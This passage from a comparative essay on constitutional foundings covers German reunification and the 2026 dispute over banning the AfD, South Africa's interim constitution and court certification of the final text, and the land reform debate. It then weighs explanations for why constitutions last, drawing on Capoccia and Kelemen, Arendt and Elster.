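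The Social Democrats and the Greens wanted a thorough revision followed by a referendum. Schmid's argument supported them, since the Basic Law was meant to be provisional because East Germans could not take part, and now they could. Some East German dissidents had helped draft a constitution that spring, with stronger social rights and more direct democracy, but the new parliament declined even to send it to a committee. Critics also warned that East Germans would feel they had joined somebody else's state.

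Supporters of accession replied that there was no time. Thousands of people were moving west every week, the East German economy was failing, and nobody knew how long the Soviet Union would continue to consent. East Germans had also just voted for the parties that promised this route. These are good reasons for using Article 23 in 1990, but they do not explain why Germany held no referendum afterwards. The governing parties agreed only to a joint commission of the Bundestag and Bundesrat, whose modest constitutional changes included a duty to protect the environment.

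Winfried Hassemer, a former vice-president of the Constitutional Court, defended this outcome in an interview with the Bundestag's magazine. He thought that people can legitimate a constitution by living under it, and he understood the fear that voters might reject a complex text for the wrong reasons, but he still called the missed vote a pity. *Support for Democracy in Eastern and Western Germany* describes the transfer of institutions as a quick success, but examines how far East Germans support the system they adopted. A referendum might have helped a little, but it could not have prevented the mass unemployment of the 1990s, a more obvious source of resentment.

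### Disputes in late 2026

The Basic Law had been amended 67 times by April 2023, according to Das Parlament's *Parlamentarischer Rat* (2023). Two later amendments were partly responses to the rise of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that came second in the February 2025 federal election with about a fifth of the vote.

In December 2024 most of the main parties voted to write the structure of the Constitutional Court into the Basic Law. Until then, a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or shortened their twelve-year terms, much as governments in Poland and Hungary had remade their courts. The amendment also permits a law that lets one chamber elect a judge if the other fails to do so in time. But the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected is still in ordinary law, so a simple majority could repeal it.

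The second amendment concerned the "debt brake", a limit on federal borrowing of 0.35 per cent of national income that had been in the Basic Law since 2009. The 2025 election gave the AfD and the Left Party together enough seats in the new Bundestag to block any amendment. The old Bundestag therefore met again that March, exempted most defence spending from the limit and approved a separate fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure. This was lawful, because the old members keep their powers until the new ones meet, but it relied on a two-thirds majority that the election had just ended.

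The largest dispute is over banning the AfD. In 2025 the domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as right-wing extremist, but a Cologne court suspended that classification in February 2026. The court was sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order, but did not find that they determined the party's overall character. dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026) reports that the full hearing will begin on 10 March 2027. news.at's *Gutachten* quotes a contrary legal opinion from the Society for Civil Rights, a campaigning group, which found that no faction in the party still publicly opposes the radicals.

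By early December, nobody entitled to apply for a ban on the AfD had done so. Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) describes a split among state interior ministers. Georg Maier of Thuringia, a Social Democrat, admits that a case might fail but thinks the constitution obliges politicians to bring it. Brandenburg's interior minister, a Christian Democrat, calls the debate a sign of helplessness. Maier has also suggested banning only individual state branches of the party.

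The AfD is clearly strong enough to meet the 2017 test, so a case would depend on its aims. A ban would cancel millions of votes, while a failed application would let the party claim that the Court had cleared it. The AfD also uses the Court like any other party. In February 2026 it lost a claim to a larger meeting room, and in November its lawyer defended the expulsion of a deputy from its parliamentary group (Reuters, *Karlsruhe prüft Fraktionsausschluss von AfD-Bundestagsabgeordnetem*, 2026).

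### What held, and what was likely anyway

The last column covers a counterfactual in which West Germany is still occupied and cut off from the east, but the Council revises the Weimar constitution instead of writing a new one.

| Feature | What became of it | Without the Basic Law |
|---|---|---|
| Federal states | Held, though they lost some powers | Almost certain; the Allies required them |
| Ceremonial president | Held | Likely; hardly anyone on the Council wanted another strong one |
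| Constructive vote of no confidence | Held; it has removed one chancellor | Possible; one state constitution already had a version |
| Eternity clause | Held; the Court has never annulled an amendment under it | Possible; Bavaria and Hesse already had similar clauses |
| Constitutional Court | Held and gained influence | Some such court was likely; its authority was not |
| Party bans | Used in 1952 and 1956, refused in 2017 | The Allies could have banned parties themselves at first |
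| Expiry under Article 146 | Never happened; the article remains | Some such clause was likely while Germany was divided |

The founding was decisive, since the Social Democrats lost the first election, kept competing under its rules and won the chancellorship twenty years later. It was also fragile. In March 1952 Stalin proposed a united and neutral Germany with free elections. Adenauer and the Western powers rejected the offer, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant it. If they had accepted and he had kept his word, an all-German assembly would probably have written a constitution, and the Basic Law would have expired within a few years, as its drafters intended.

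## South Africa, 1993 to 1996

West Germany's founders called their Basic Law provisional but never replaced it. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, by contrast, gave an elected assembly two years to write its replacement, and the assembly finished one day before the deadline.

Under apartheid, the system of racial rule that began in 1948, a white minority held almost all political power. The government assigned black South Africans to "homelands", where they could supposedly exercise the rights it denied them elsewhere. By the late 1980s it was using emergency powers to keep control, and foreign sanctions were hurting the economy. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, had wide support but no prospect of defeating the army. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalised the ANC, released Nelson Mandela and offered to negotiate.

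### Who could write the rules

The two sides agreed fairly early that the country needed a new constitution, but not on who should write it. The Constitutional Court later described the deadlock in a judgment reproduced on the legal database MalawiLII. The government and other minority groups were prepared to give up power, but they insisted on helping to draw up the framework they would live under. The liberation movements thought that only elected representatives could write a constitution. The ANC's leaders did not claim that right for themselves, since nobody had elected them either.

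Sieyès would have sided with the ANC, because he held that constituent power belonged to the nation, and most of the nation had never voted. But de Klerk's government controlled the army, the police and the civil service, and a peaceful election required its cooperation.

### From breakdown to agreement

Formal talks began in December 1991, and in March 1992 white voters endorsed them by 69 per cent to 31. The talks broke down in May over the majority that an elected assembly would need to adopt a constitution. De Klerk's National Party wanted up to three-quarters, along with a senate that could block the text. The ANC was willing to accept 70 per cent for most of the text, but only if a referendum could end a deadlock. A higher threshold made it more likely that the National Party could veto the constitution after losing the election.

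On 17 June 1992 supporters of Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party, killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of helping the attackers and broke off negotiations. In September soldiers from the Ciskei homeland shot dead 28 ANC marchers at Bisho. Political violence killed about 14,000 people between 1990 and the 1994 election. After Bisho, both leaderships had reason to fear losing control of their supporters.

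Mandela and de Klerk signed the Record of Understanding on 26 September 1992. The government accepted that a single elected body would write the constitution within a fixed time, bound only by principles agreed in advance. The ANC accepted that there would be no legal gap between the old order and the new, and that a government of national unity would rule in the meantime. Mangosuthu Buthelezi, Inkatha's leader, objected that the two men had settled the country's future without him and withdrew from the talks.

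Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party, had meanwhile published an article that year proposing that the ANC offer "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire. They included compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years and guarantees of jobs or pensions for existing civil servants. Slovo reasoned that the ANC had not defeated the government, and that officials and soldiers who expected to be dismissed could wreck a new government from inside. He opposed any permanent minority veto. Some ANC leaders thought he was conceding far too much, but it was hard to accuse him of weakness because he had been chief of staff of the movement's armed wing. The ANC adopted a version of his proposal in November.

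Twenty-six parties resumed negotiations in April 1993. They made decisions by "sufficient consensus", which in practice meant that the ANC and the government agreed. That month a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, the most popular Communist leader. Mandela appealed for calm on television, and the negotiators responded by setting the election for 27 April 1994. They approved the interim constitution on 18 November 1993.

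Some dangerous people were still outside the agreement. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces, was organising Afrikaners for possible armed resistance until March 1994, when he decided to contest the election instead. Parliament added a thirty-fourth principle, on self-determination for cultural communities, largely to bring him in. Inkatha joined a week before polling day, after the ballot papers had been printed, so officials stuck its name on the bottom by hand.

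### How the two stages worked

The settlement divided the making of the constitution between people with the power to prevent it and people with a mandate to write it.

1. The negotiators wrote the interim constitution, including the list of principles. The old parliament enacted it in December 1993, so the apartheid state's own legal procedure ended apartheid rule.
2. All adults elected a new parliament in April 1994. Its two houses, with 490 members in total, sat together as the Constitutional Assembly.
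3. The Assembly had two years from the first sitting of the lower house to adopt a constitution by two-thirds of its members, or 327 votes.
4. If a text won only a simple majority, a panel of experts would try to find a compromise. After that, a referendum could adopt the text with 60 per cent of the vote. If the referendum failed, there would be a new election and another attempt.
5. No text could take effect until a new Constitutional Court had certified that every provision complied with the principles.

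The ANC won 62.6 per cent of the vote and 312 of the 490 seats, 15 short of two-thirds. It therefore needed votes from other parties, but the referendum limited the concessions they could demand. If they blocked the text, it would go to a popular vote in which the ANC needed 60 per cent, slightly less than it had just won. The principles protected the minority parties better than their seats did, because a text adopted by referendum would also have had to comply with them.

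The principles required, among other things, regular elections with universal suffrage, a bill of rights that courts could enforce, an independent judiciary, and provinces with real powers. They also covered proportional representation, collective bargaining and the role of traditional leaders. They did not require power-sharing in the final constitution or give any racial group a veto. Both sides could accept most of the list, partly because the ANC had promised a bill of rights since the 1980s and white politicians who were about to lose power had come to see its value.

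No parliament could amend the principles or the certification requirement, so together they worked as an eternity clause for the few years until the final constitution took effect. The principles then lapsed, and later parliaments could depart from them through ordinary constitutional amendments. The outgoing government thus had a say in the final constitution's initial content but no legal control over later changes.

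Power-sharing expired in the same way. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the lower house, the National Assembly, could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 was entitled to cabinet posts. The National Party won 82 seats, so de Klerk served under Mandela. He tried to get power-sharing into the final constitution, failed, and took his party out of the government in mid-1996. Its departure caused surprisingly little alarm. By then white officials and officers had worked under an ANC-led government for two years without the purge that many had feared.

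### The court says no

The Heritage Portal, a South African history site, points out that certification was odd because unelected judges would test the work of an elected assembly against principles that unelected negotiators had written. The court addressed this by reading the principles broadly and holding that it had no role in judging the Assembly's political choices within them. Where a clause had two reasonable meanings, the judges would adopt the one that complied with the principles. They added that later courts should keep to that meaning except in "the most compelling circumstances", which gave the principles some influence after they had lapsed.

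The Assembly adopted its text on 8 May 1996 by 421 votes to 2, with ten abstentions. Viljoen's party, the Freedom Front, abstained. Inkatha had been boycotting the Assembly since 1995 because the ANC had not honoured a promise of international mediation. The Constitutional Court describes the certification hearing in July as probably the largest in South African legal history, with at least 47 advocates. Five political parties and 84 other bodies and individuals lodged objections, and the written arguments filled about 2,500 pages.

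On 6 September the judges unanimously refused to certify the text, though they called it "a monumental achievement" and found that its basic structure complied. The defects included these:

- The bill of rights let employers' organisations bargain collectively but did not give the same right to an individual employer, which the principles required.
- Amendments needed a two-thirds vote but no other special procedure, and the bill of rights had no more protection than the rest of the constitution.
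- The provinces had substantially weaker powers than under the interim constitution.

The Assembly passed a revised text on 11 October by 369 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. The provinces regained some of their powers. Amending the bill of rights now takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Amending the founding values in Section 1, such as racial equality and regular elections, takes three-quarters of the National Assembly and six provinces.

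The Constitutional Court's December ruling, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), unanimously approved the revision. The judges found that the Assembly had "conscientiously" corrected eight defective provisions and dismissed the remaining objections, including 16 from Inkatha, the small liberal Democratic Party and the province of KwaZulu-Natal. Mandela signed the constitution on 10 December at Sharpeville, where police had killed 69 protesters in 1960.

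The corrections were modest, but certification probably had most of its effect before the court's hearings in July 1996, because drafters who know that a court will check every clause have a reason to stay within the limits from the start. The court's refusal to certify the first text also proved to the minority parties that it would rule against an assembly dominated by the ANC. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the delegates had ignored their instructions, and no court could hold them to the resolution of Congress.

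### What the public changed

The Assembly advertised on radio, on television and in comic strips, held meetings around the country and invited anyone to write in. It received about two million submissions, most of them signatures on petitions. It also published successive drafts, so the public could follow the argument, which had not been possible in Philadelphia.

Clauses that the public changed are much harder to find. The parties had settled positions on most subjects, and many submissions repeated one of those positions. Polls showed strong support for the death penalty, which the Constitutional Court had struck down in 1995, but the ANC opposed it and the final text did not bring it back. Campaigners did help keep the ban on discrimination based on sexual orientation, which some churches wanted removed, but it was already in the interim constitution. The ANC and the National Party settled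 the last disputes, over property, employers' right to lock out workers and single-language schools, in private meetings just before the deadline.

Some objectors complained to the court that the Assembly had ignored their submissions. The judges replied that they had neither the power nor the practical means to find out. The consultation may still have made people more willing to accept the result, a possibility that cross-national studies of participation have tried to test. Hassen Ebrahim calls the constitution the "birth certificate of the South African nation" in South African History Online's *The Soul of a Nation*, but he ran the Assembly's administration, so he is not a neutral source.

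### What politics looks like under the constitution

South Africa held seven national elections under universal suffrage between 1994 and 2024. The first six did not fully test the settlement, because the ANC won a majority each time and never had to decide whether to give up power. In May 2024 its share of the vote fell to 40 per cent. It accepted the result and formed a coalition. Its largest partner was the Democratic Alliance, a liberal party that draws much of its support from white and other minority voters. The interim constitution had required the ANC to share the cabinet in 1994, but in 2024 the party shared power because it lacked the seats to govern alone. The coalition also included Inkatha, which had boycotted the Constitutional Assembly, and the successor to the Freedom Front, which had abstained in the 1996 vote on the final constitution.

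The courts have faced harder tests. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to let public hospitals provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies, against the wishes of a president who doubted the science. In 2016 it held that President Jacob Zuma had violated the constitution by ignoring an order to repay public money spent on his private home, and he paid. In 2021, when he was out of office, it sentenced him to 15 months in prison for refusing to testify to a corruption inquiry. He surrendered to the police, and more than 300 people died in the riots that followed.

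In *Constituting Democracy*, the legal scholar Heinz Klug argues that the court was central to the settlement because it let parties with incompatible ideas of the future agree on a text. Each could hope that the judges would later interpret the text its way. Formal theorists have developed a further explanation, that the court was insurance for a party that expected to lose elections. Klug's account fits the property clause especially well.

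### Did the settlement protect white wealth?

A 1913 law had confined most black landholding to about 7 per cent of the country, and a later law raised this to 13 per cent. In 1994 white people owned nearly all commercial farmland, much of it because the state had forbidden anyone else to buy it. A constitution that protects existing property also protects the results of such laws, unless it makes an exception.

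Section 25 of the constitution protects property but also allows land reform. The state may expropriate property only in the public interest or for a public purpose, and it must pay compensation. But the public interest explicitly includes land reform, and the compensation has to be "just and equitable". Market value is only one factor in setting it, along with others such as how the owner got the land and how much the state had spent on it. People who lost land to racist laws after 19 June 1913 can claim it back or seek other redress.

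The Mail & Guardian's *SA’s Constitution at 30, a shared compact* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the compromises of the 1990s constrained redistribution and that people have used the constitution to defend existing privilege. The economist Sampie Terreblanche argued more fully that business leaders and the ANC had reached an understanding in the early 1990s that left the economy's owners in place and most of the poor no better off. Other critics also object to the protection of apartheid officials' jobs and to the independence of the central bank, which was one of the binding principles.

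Land and wealth in South Africa remained very unequally distributed more than two decades after the settlement. A government audit in 2017 found that white people, about 8 per cent of the population, owned 72 per cent of the farmland that belonged to individuals. The economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimated in 2020 that the richest tenth of adults held about 86 per cent of household wealth, and found no sign that this concentration had fallen since apartheid ended.

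Defenders of the constitution reply that governments never used the powers Section 25 gave them. In the 1990s the ANC chose to buy land from willing sellers at market prices, which the constitution did not require. A panel chaired by Kgalema Motlanthe, a former president, reported in 2017 that less than 0.4 per cent of the national budget went to land reform. The panel thought corruption, weak administration and lack of political will had held back land reform more than the duty to pay compensation had. In Daily Maverick's *The Constitution’s promise is still contested and still unfinished* (2026), Mbali Ntuli, a former provincial legislator who runs a civic organisation, rejects the claim that the constitution made land reform impossible, though she thinks it fair to ask whether the transition left economic power too concentrated.

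The defenders have the stronger argument on land, though judges have not always read Section 25 as generously as the defenders suggest. In the Msiza case, the Land Claims Court set compensation at 1.5 million rand for a farm with a market value of 1.8 million. In 2017 an appeal court raised it to market value.

The ANC's own choices are better evidence on the wider economy than the constitution's text. In June 1996, while the final constitution was still before the court, the government adopted a programme of smaller deficits and freer trade that none of the 34 principles required. Its ministers feared that investors would leave, a risk that an assembly not bound by the principles would also have faced.

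### The failed amendment and the 2025 act

The ANC resolved in 2017 to seek expropriation without compensation. Its bill to amend Section 25 came to a vote in the National Assembly on 7 December 2021 and got 204 votes, with 145 against, short of the 267 needed for a two-thirds majority. The Democratic Alliance opposed the bill as a threat to property, while the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical left party, opposed it for not putting all land under state custody. The ANC held only 230 seats, so it needed a partner. The Economic Freedom Fighters' 44 seats would have been enough to pass the bill in the Assembly, but the two parties did not agree on the wording.

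President Cyril Ramaphosa then pursued part of the same aim through ordinary law. Under the Expropriation Act, which he signed in January 2025, paying nothing may be just and equitable in certain cases, such as when the owner has abandoned the land or is holding it unused in the hope that its price will rise. This relies on reading "just and equitable" to include zero. Japanese cabinets had likewise reinterpreted Article 9 when they could not amend it, but the South African government has more room because Section 25 sets no minimum compensation. The Democratic Alliance challenged the act in court while serving in Ramaphosa's cabinet.

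An amendment would be harder to pass now than in 2021. The ANC, the Economic Freedom Fighters and uMkhonto weSizwe, the party Zuma joined after breaking with the ANC, won 256 seats between them in the 2024 election. Even voting together, they would be 11 short of two-thirds.

### Thirty years on

The official commemoration will take place on 10 December 2026 at Constitution Hill, according to the South African Government's *30th Anniversary of The Constitution of South Africa*. The Constitutional Court sits there, on the site of a prison that once held Gandhi and Mandela. The anniversary has prompted much criticism, even from the government. In *Celebrating 30 years of SA’s constitution*, deputy justice minister Andries Nel (2026) concedes that inequality, unemployment and corruption still keep many people from enjoying their rights.

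Mbekezeli Benjamin of Judges Matter, a group that monitors the judiciary, told Daily Maverick that land restitution had been an "abject failure". He also listed gains, including social grants, school meals and same-sex marriage, and blamed the systems meant to carry out the constitution rather than its text. Pierre de Vos, a constitutional lawyer at the University of Cape Town, similarly praises the Constitutional Court in IT-Online's *SA’s democracy can’t be taken for granted* (2026) but warns that no constitution can make up for weak government.

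These assessments come mostly from people who work with the constitution and believe in it, so their agreement that the text is sound should not count for much. Zuma's party takes a more radical position and wants parliament to be supreme again, as it was under apartheid. It won 14.6 per cent of the vote in 2024 on that programme. Most of its voters probably chose it for other reasons, particularly in Zuma's home province, but the proposal did not deter them.

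### The ledger

The last column shows a hypothetical case in which white rule still ended by negotiation, but an elected assembly could write any constitution it liked, without binding principles or certification.

| Feature | What became of it | Without the two-stage settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for all adults | Held through seven national elections | Certain |
| Proportional representation | Held; independent candidates could stand from 2024 | Doubtful; single-member districts would have favoured the ANC |
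| Courts can strike down laws | Held; governments have usually obeyed | Likely, though perhaps with weaker courts |
| Provinces with their own powers | Held in law; they raise very little of their own revenue | Weaker provinces were likely |
| Compulsory power-sharing | Ended on schedule in 1999, three years after the National Party left | Unlikely |
| Compensation for expropriated property | Held; an amendment failed in 2021 and an act of 2025 allows zero in some cases | Some protection was likely, on terms less favourable to owners |
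| Concentrated ownership of land and wealth | Changed slowly | Some more redistribution was possible; a large change was doubtful |

The founding settled who may vote and who may judge, and parties that once refused to take part have since governed under its rules. The negotiators agreed on wording that left open who should own the land, and parliament and the courts are still arguing about it.

The agreement was also fragile, since Hani's murder or a decision by Viljoen to fight could have ended it before anyone voted. If it had collapsed in 1993, the most likely alternative was more years of violence, and the winner might have had much more control over the eventual constitution.

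## What comparing the five cases can show

Four of the five foundings settled the main question they faced, while the French constitution of 1791 collapsed within a year and its successor never took effect. Comparing the cases is good for ruling out simple explanations of what the other four had that France lacked, but much worse for confirming one.

### Critical junctures and paired cases

Political scientists call a moment like 1787 a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome being studied. Economic and organisational constraints loosen, and the choice made then narrows later choices. A period is critical only in relation to a particular institution. The years 1945 to 1947 were critical for Japan's emperor, but hardly for its civil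 service, which the occupiers left largely intact. A juncture may also end without change, because leaders may come close to replacing an institution and then restore it.

Historians often disagree about which of two moments mattered more. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

criticalness = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ / *T*₀)

Here *P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.6 gives a first factor of 0.33, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 gives only 0.05. Taking the logarithm of time keeps distant events from automatically scoring highest. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thinking and do not expect anyone to calculate scores. This is sensible, because nobody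 knows the probabilities for 1787 or 1946.

One recommended way to estimate what else could have happened is to look at options that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected. Another country can sometimes help, because it may have taken the path that the first one rejected. Paired comparison builds on this idea. It takes two cases that were alike in most respects but ended differently, and looks for the cause among the remaining differences. The five foundings make poor pairs. Philadelphia in 1787 and Tokyo in 1946, for example, differed in almost everything.

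### The trouble with famous cases

Most failed constitutions are less well known than these five. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) counts revolutions in more than fifty countries in 1848, including the small German and Italian states. Many of these countries adopted constitutions that victorious counter-revolutionaries soon replaced. Poland adopted a constitution in 1791, a few months before France, and lost it to a Russian invasion the following year. Failure would look far more common in a sample that included these cases. The American case is especially unrepresentative because, as Versteeg and Zackin point out, it is the oldest surviving national constitution.

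The five cases can also cover at most five of the 64 ways in which six possible causes, each present or absent, can combine. Because France's is the only founding of the five that failed, any feature unique to it fits the evidence perfectly as a cause of failure, even an implausible one such as its deputies swearing an oath in a tennis court.

The cases are also not independent. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that people in later crises may know how earlier ones ended. West Germany's founders had Weimar in mind, and South Africa's negotiators studied both the German constitution and Zimbabwe's experience.

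Even so, a few cases can refute a strict claim. One decisive founding without a feature shows that the feature is not necessary, and one failed founding with it shows that it is not sufficient. The feature might still improve the odds. As *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out, writers across the literature on critical junctures often leave it unclear whether they are claiming that a feature is necessary, sufficient or only helpful.

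### Weimar, East Germany and Zimbabwe

Three less successful foundings make better partners for the famous ones.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 also followed a lost war. Elster explains in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that the assembly met in Weimar to get away from the fighting in Berlin. The three parties behind the constitution won 76 per cent of the vote in January 1919 but only about 44 per cent in June 1920, and they never had a majority together again. The army had survived the defeat under officers who mostly disliked the republic, and no foreign power was committed to defending it. In 1949, West Germany had no army and the Allies had troops all over the country.

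East Germany's constitution took effect in October 1949, five months after the Basic Law, in a population that had lived through the same dictatorship and defeat. It promised secret elections and independent judges. In 1950 the Communist-led government offered voters a single list of candidates and announced that over 99 per cent had approved it. The constitution remained in force until 1968 but never constrained the ruling party. The most important difference from West Germany was the occupier, but the two economies also diverged because the Soviet Union took heavy reparations.

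Zimbabwe is the closest match for South Africa. British mediators brokered its settlement at Lancaster House in London in 1979. The settlement reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters for seven years and gave landowners strong protection for ten years. Robert Mugabe's party won about 63 per cent of the main vote in 1980, almost exactly the ANC's share in 1994. In the following years the army killed thousands of civilians in the region that supported his main rival. In 1987 parliament abolished the white seats and made Mugabe an executive president, and his rival's party agreed to merge with his. When judges ruled against the seizure of white-owned farms in 2000, the government ignored them.

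South Africa and Zimbabwe both used protections that expired, so sunset clauses alone cannot explain South Africa's better record. In South Africa, an elected assembly wrote the permanent constitution and a new court reviewed it, whereas Zimbabwe kept the text agreed in London and amended it piece by piece. But South Africa also had a larger economy, stronger unions and a ruling party with a longer tradition of internal argument, and any of these might have mattered more.

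### Six possible causes

The table compares the five cases on six candidate causes. The last two columns list cases that rule out each cause as a necessary or a sufficient condition.

| Possible cause | United States | France, 1791 | Japan | West Germany | South Africa | Decisive without it | Failed despite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest rivals took part | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly | Japan | France |
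| One side defeated, or both exhausted | No | No | Defeat | Defeat | Stalemate | United States | Weimar |
| Outside power enforced it | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | United States, South Africa | East Germany |
| Easy to amend | No | No | No | Fairly | Fairly | United States, Japan | Weimar |
| Authors stayed out of later office | No | Yes | Mostly | No | No | United States, West Germany | France |
| Strong growth afterwards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | South Africa | Zimbabwe |

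France included the most dangerous rival, Louis XVI, who had a veto and ran the executive. Nobles and bishops also sat in the Assembly. Japan's occupiers instead removed rivals, disbanding the army and barring about 200,000 people from public life. Removing rivals may be a substitute for including them. If so, inclusion matters most where no side can remove the others, as in South Africa.

Defeat and exhaustion are hard to define. American taxpayers were exhausted in 1787, but neither side in the constitutional dispute had defeated the other. If a debt crisis counts as exhaustion, the French crown was exhausted too, and the condition no longer distinguishes the foundings that succeeded from those that failed.

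Outside enforcement can keep a regime in power, as it did in East Germany, without making that regime obey its own constitution. It can make the regime obey only if the occupier wants the constitution's rules to work.

The cases also refute the opposite theory, that a constitution must be hard to amend if it is to last. The Basic Law has lasted through dozens of amendments, and the French constitution of 1791 failed despite its slow amendment procedure. In Weimar, parliament could meet the two-thirds requirement so easily that it often passed laws that departed from the constitution without changing its text.

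Keeping drafters out of later office worked badly in France, but Japan's American drafters never held office under their constitution either. Yoshida, who steered it through the Diet, governed for most of the following seven years. In South Africa, Cyril Ramaphosa chaired the Constitutional Assembly and later became president. In the decisive cases, it was therefore common for people who helped make a constitution to govern under it later, but this also happened in Weimar and does not guarantee success.

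Economic growth has the clearest exceptions as an explanation for why settlements last. South Africa's income per person has hardly risen since about 2010, and roughly a third of its workforce is unemployed, yet the ANC accepted losing its majority in 2024. Zimbabwe's economy grew at a respectable rate in the 1980s while Mugabe dismantled the settlement.

One pattern does fit all eight cases. By the first serious test of each decisive founding, no group with an effective army was trying to make the constitution fail, because an occupier had disarmed such groups or they had accepted the terms. In France, by contrast, the king was hoping for rescue by foreign armies, and in East Germany and Zimbabwe the rulers used force against the rules they had promised to follow. The American exception also fits, because the settlement on slavery failed once eleven states were willing to fight. But this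 description was chosen to fit the cases after looking at them, and it is close to the truism that constitutions survive when nobody able to overthrow them wants to. The eight cases cannot explain why people with armies accept a constitution, which is the harder question.

### Arendt on poverty

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), thought that poverty explained why the American founding succeeded and the French one failed. Most white Americans were poor but not desperate, so their leaders could concentrate on forms of government. In France, desperate crowds drove the revolution, and its leaders came to see their task as relieving misery rather than founding free institutions. Arendt cites Jefferson's estimate that nineteen million of France's twenty million people were worse off than the most wretched individual in the United States.

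She acknowledges that in the mid-eighteenth century about 400,000 black people, most of them enslaved, lived in America alongside 1.85 million white people, and she thinks abject misery was probably less common in Europe. This damages her theory more than she allows, because America did have miserable people but excluded them from politics so completely that they could not press their needs on the founders.

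Other foundings also survived widespread misery. In May 1946, a month before the Diet began debating the constitution, around 250,000 people gathered outside the imperial palace in Tokyo to demand food. Germans had gone hungry for much of the three years before the Parliamentary Council met. Arendt could answer that occupiers fed both populations and kept the crowds away from the drafting, but that answer does not apply to South Africa, where millions of very poor people voted for the assembly that wrote the constitution.

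Her chronology is also a problem. She thinks compassion for the poor took over only after the Girondins, a group of moderate republicans, had failed to establish a republican constitution. But they lost power in June 1793, ten months after the constitution of 1791 fell in a conflict over war and the royal veto. Her explanation fits the suspension of the 1793 constitution better, but the crowd that invaded the Convention in 1795 demanded both bread and that constitution, so they evidently did not think they had to choose between food and political freedom.

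### Elster on the rules of assemblies

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, looks for the explanation inside the assembly. He distinguishes three motives: interest, passion, and reason (an impartial concern for the public good or individual rights). Elster argues that secrecy encourages hard bargaining over interests but also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Public debate makes speakers appeal to the common good, but vanity and fear of the audience make them reluctant to give way. The Philadelphia convention met almost entirely in secret, while the Paris assembly met almost entirely in public.

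This explains some of the content of the French constitution. Radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of their opponents circulated in Paris. Elster thinks the resulting fear had much to do with the defeat of a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. In August 1789 three leading deputies had offered the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier both, provided that the king gave up the power to dissolve the assembly and that conventions met periodically to revise the constitution. Mounier refused, saying he would not compromise on principle, though historians have suggested that he simply expected to win.

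His refusal is the kind of near miss that Capoccia and Kelemen recommend studying, but it gives little support to the idea that better deliberation would have saved the constitution. Under the bargain he refused, Louis could have blocked the emergency measures of June 1792 permanently, and nobody could have called an election to resolve the conflict. The insurrection might have come just as soon. Regular revision would have helped only if a convention had been due at the time.

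Elster's main recommendation is that a special assembly write the constitution, because an ordinary legislature will give itself too much power. The United States and West Germany did this. Japan and South Africa used their parliaments, and both parliaments accepted courts that could strike down their laws. They had little choice, though, because Japan was under occupation and South Africa's parliament had to follow binding principles. Whether the makers were elected does not distinguish the constitutions that succeeded from those that failed either. Leaving aside shams, elected assemblies made every modern constitution except the French one of 1958, according to *Constituent Assemblies* by Elster, Gargarella and colleagues.

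All four decisive foundings involved private bargaining. So did Weimar, where the parties used it to settle their dispute over church schools. Private bargaining may help people reach agreement, but it does not make the agreement last.

Elster later became more cautious. In his chapter on the channels of constitution making, he accepts that passion can help people make a clean break with the past, and describes the historical evidence as mostly anecdotal. He thinks we can use it to identify mechanisms that may be at work, but not their net effect. That seems right. His theory helps explain why an assembly chose one clause over another, but is much less useful for predicting whether people will obey the resulting constitution.

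### Later events

The foundings may have been ordinary bargains that look decisive because of later luck. One way to test this is to check when the losers accepted the new rules and what had happened by then.

In the American case, territorial expansion and nostalgia for the founders mostly don't explain why people accepted the Constitution. Calls for a second convention had nearly disappeared by 1791, long before either could have had an effect. Early prosperity and Washington's reputation did help. American Heritage's *The Framers’ Coup* quotes Madison's remark that the same text from "an obscure individual" would have attracted little attention from most of its admirers.

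Japan and West Germany fit the theory better. In 1955 the new LDP, which wanted to revise the constitution, was about a dozen seats short of two-thirds of Japan's lower house and much further short in the upper house. With a few more conservative victories in those years, the 1947 constitution, a product of the occupation, might have been short-lived. In West Germany, pride in political institutions grew only after a long boom. South Africa's constitution has had less time, and the country's ruling party first lost its majority 28 years after the final text was adopted.

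Later events can help a founding last, and the founding can still matter. West Germany's boom strengthened attachment to the Basic Law because it was the constitution in force, but the boom would probably have done the same for any tolerable democratic constitution. The boom therefore made the settlement more persistent and made the result depend less on the particular text.

An essay in the British magazine UnHerd (2023) suggests a different later cause, veneration. It treats American reverence for the settlement of 1787 as typical of nations founded in revolution, and compares it with attitudes in Cuba and the Soviet Union. But a country can revere its revolution without keeping its constitution. The French celebrate their revolution every July and have replaced their constitution more than a dozen times, and the Soviet Union also went through several constitutions while honouring its revolution.

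### Early plasticity, later rigidity

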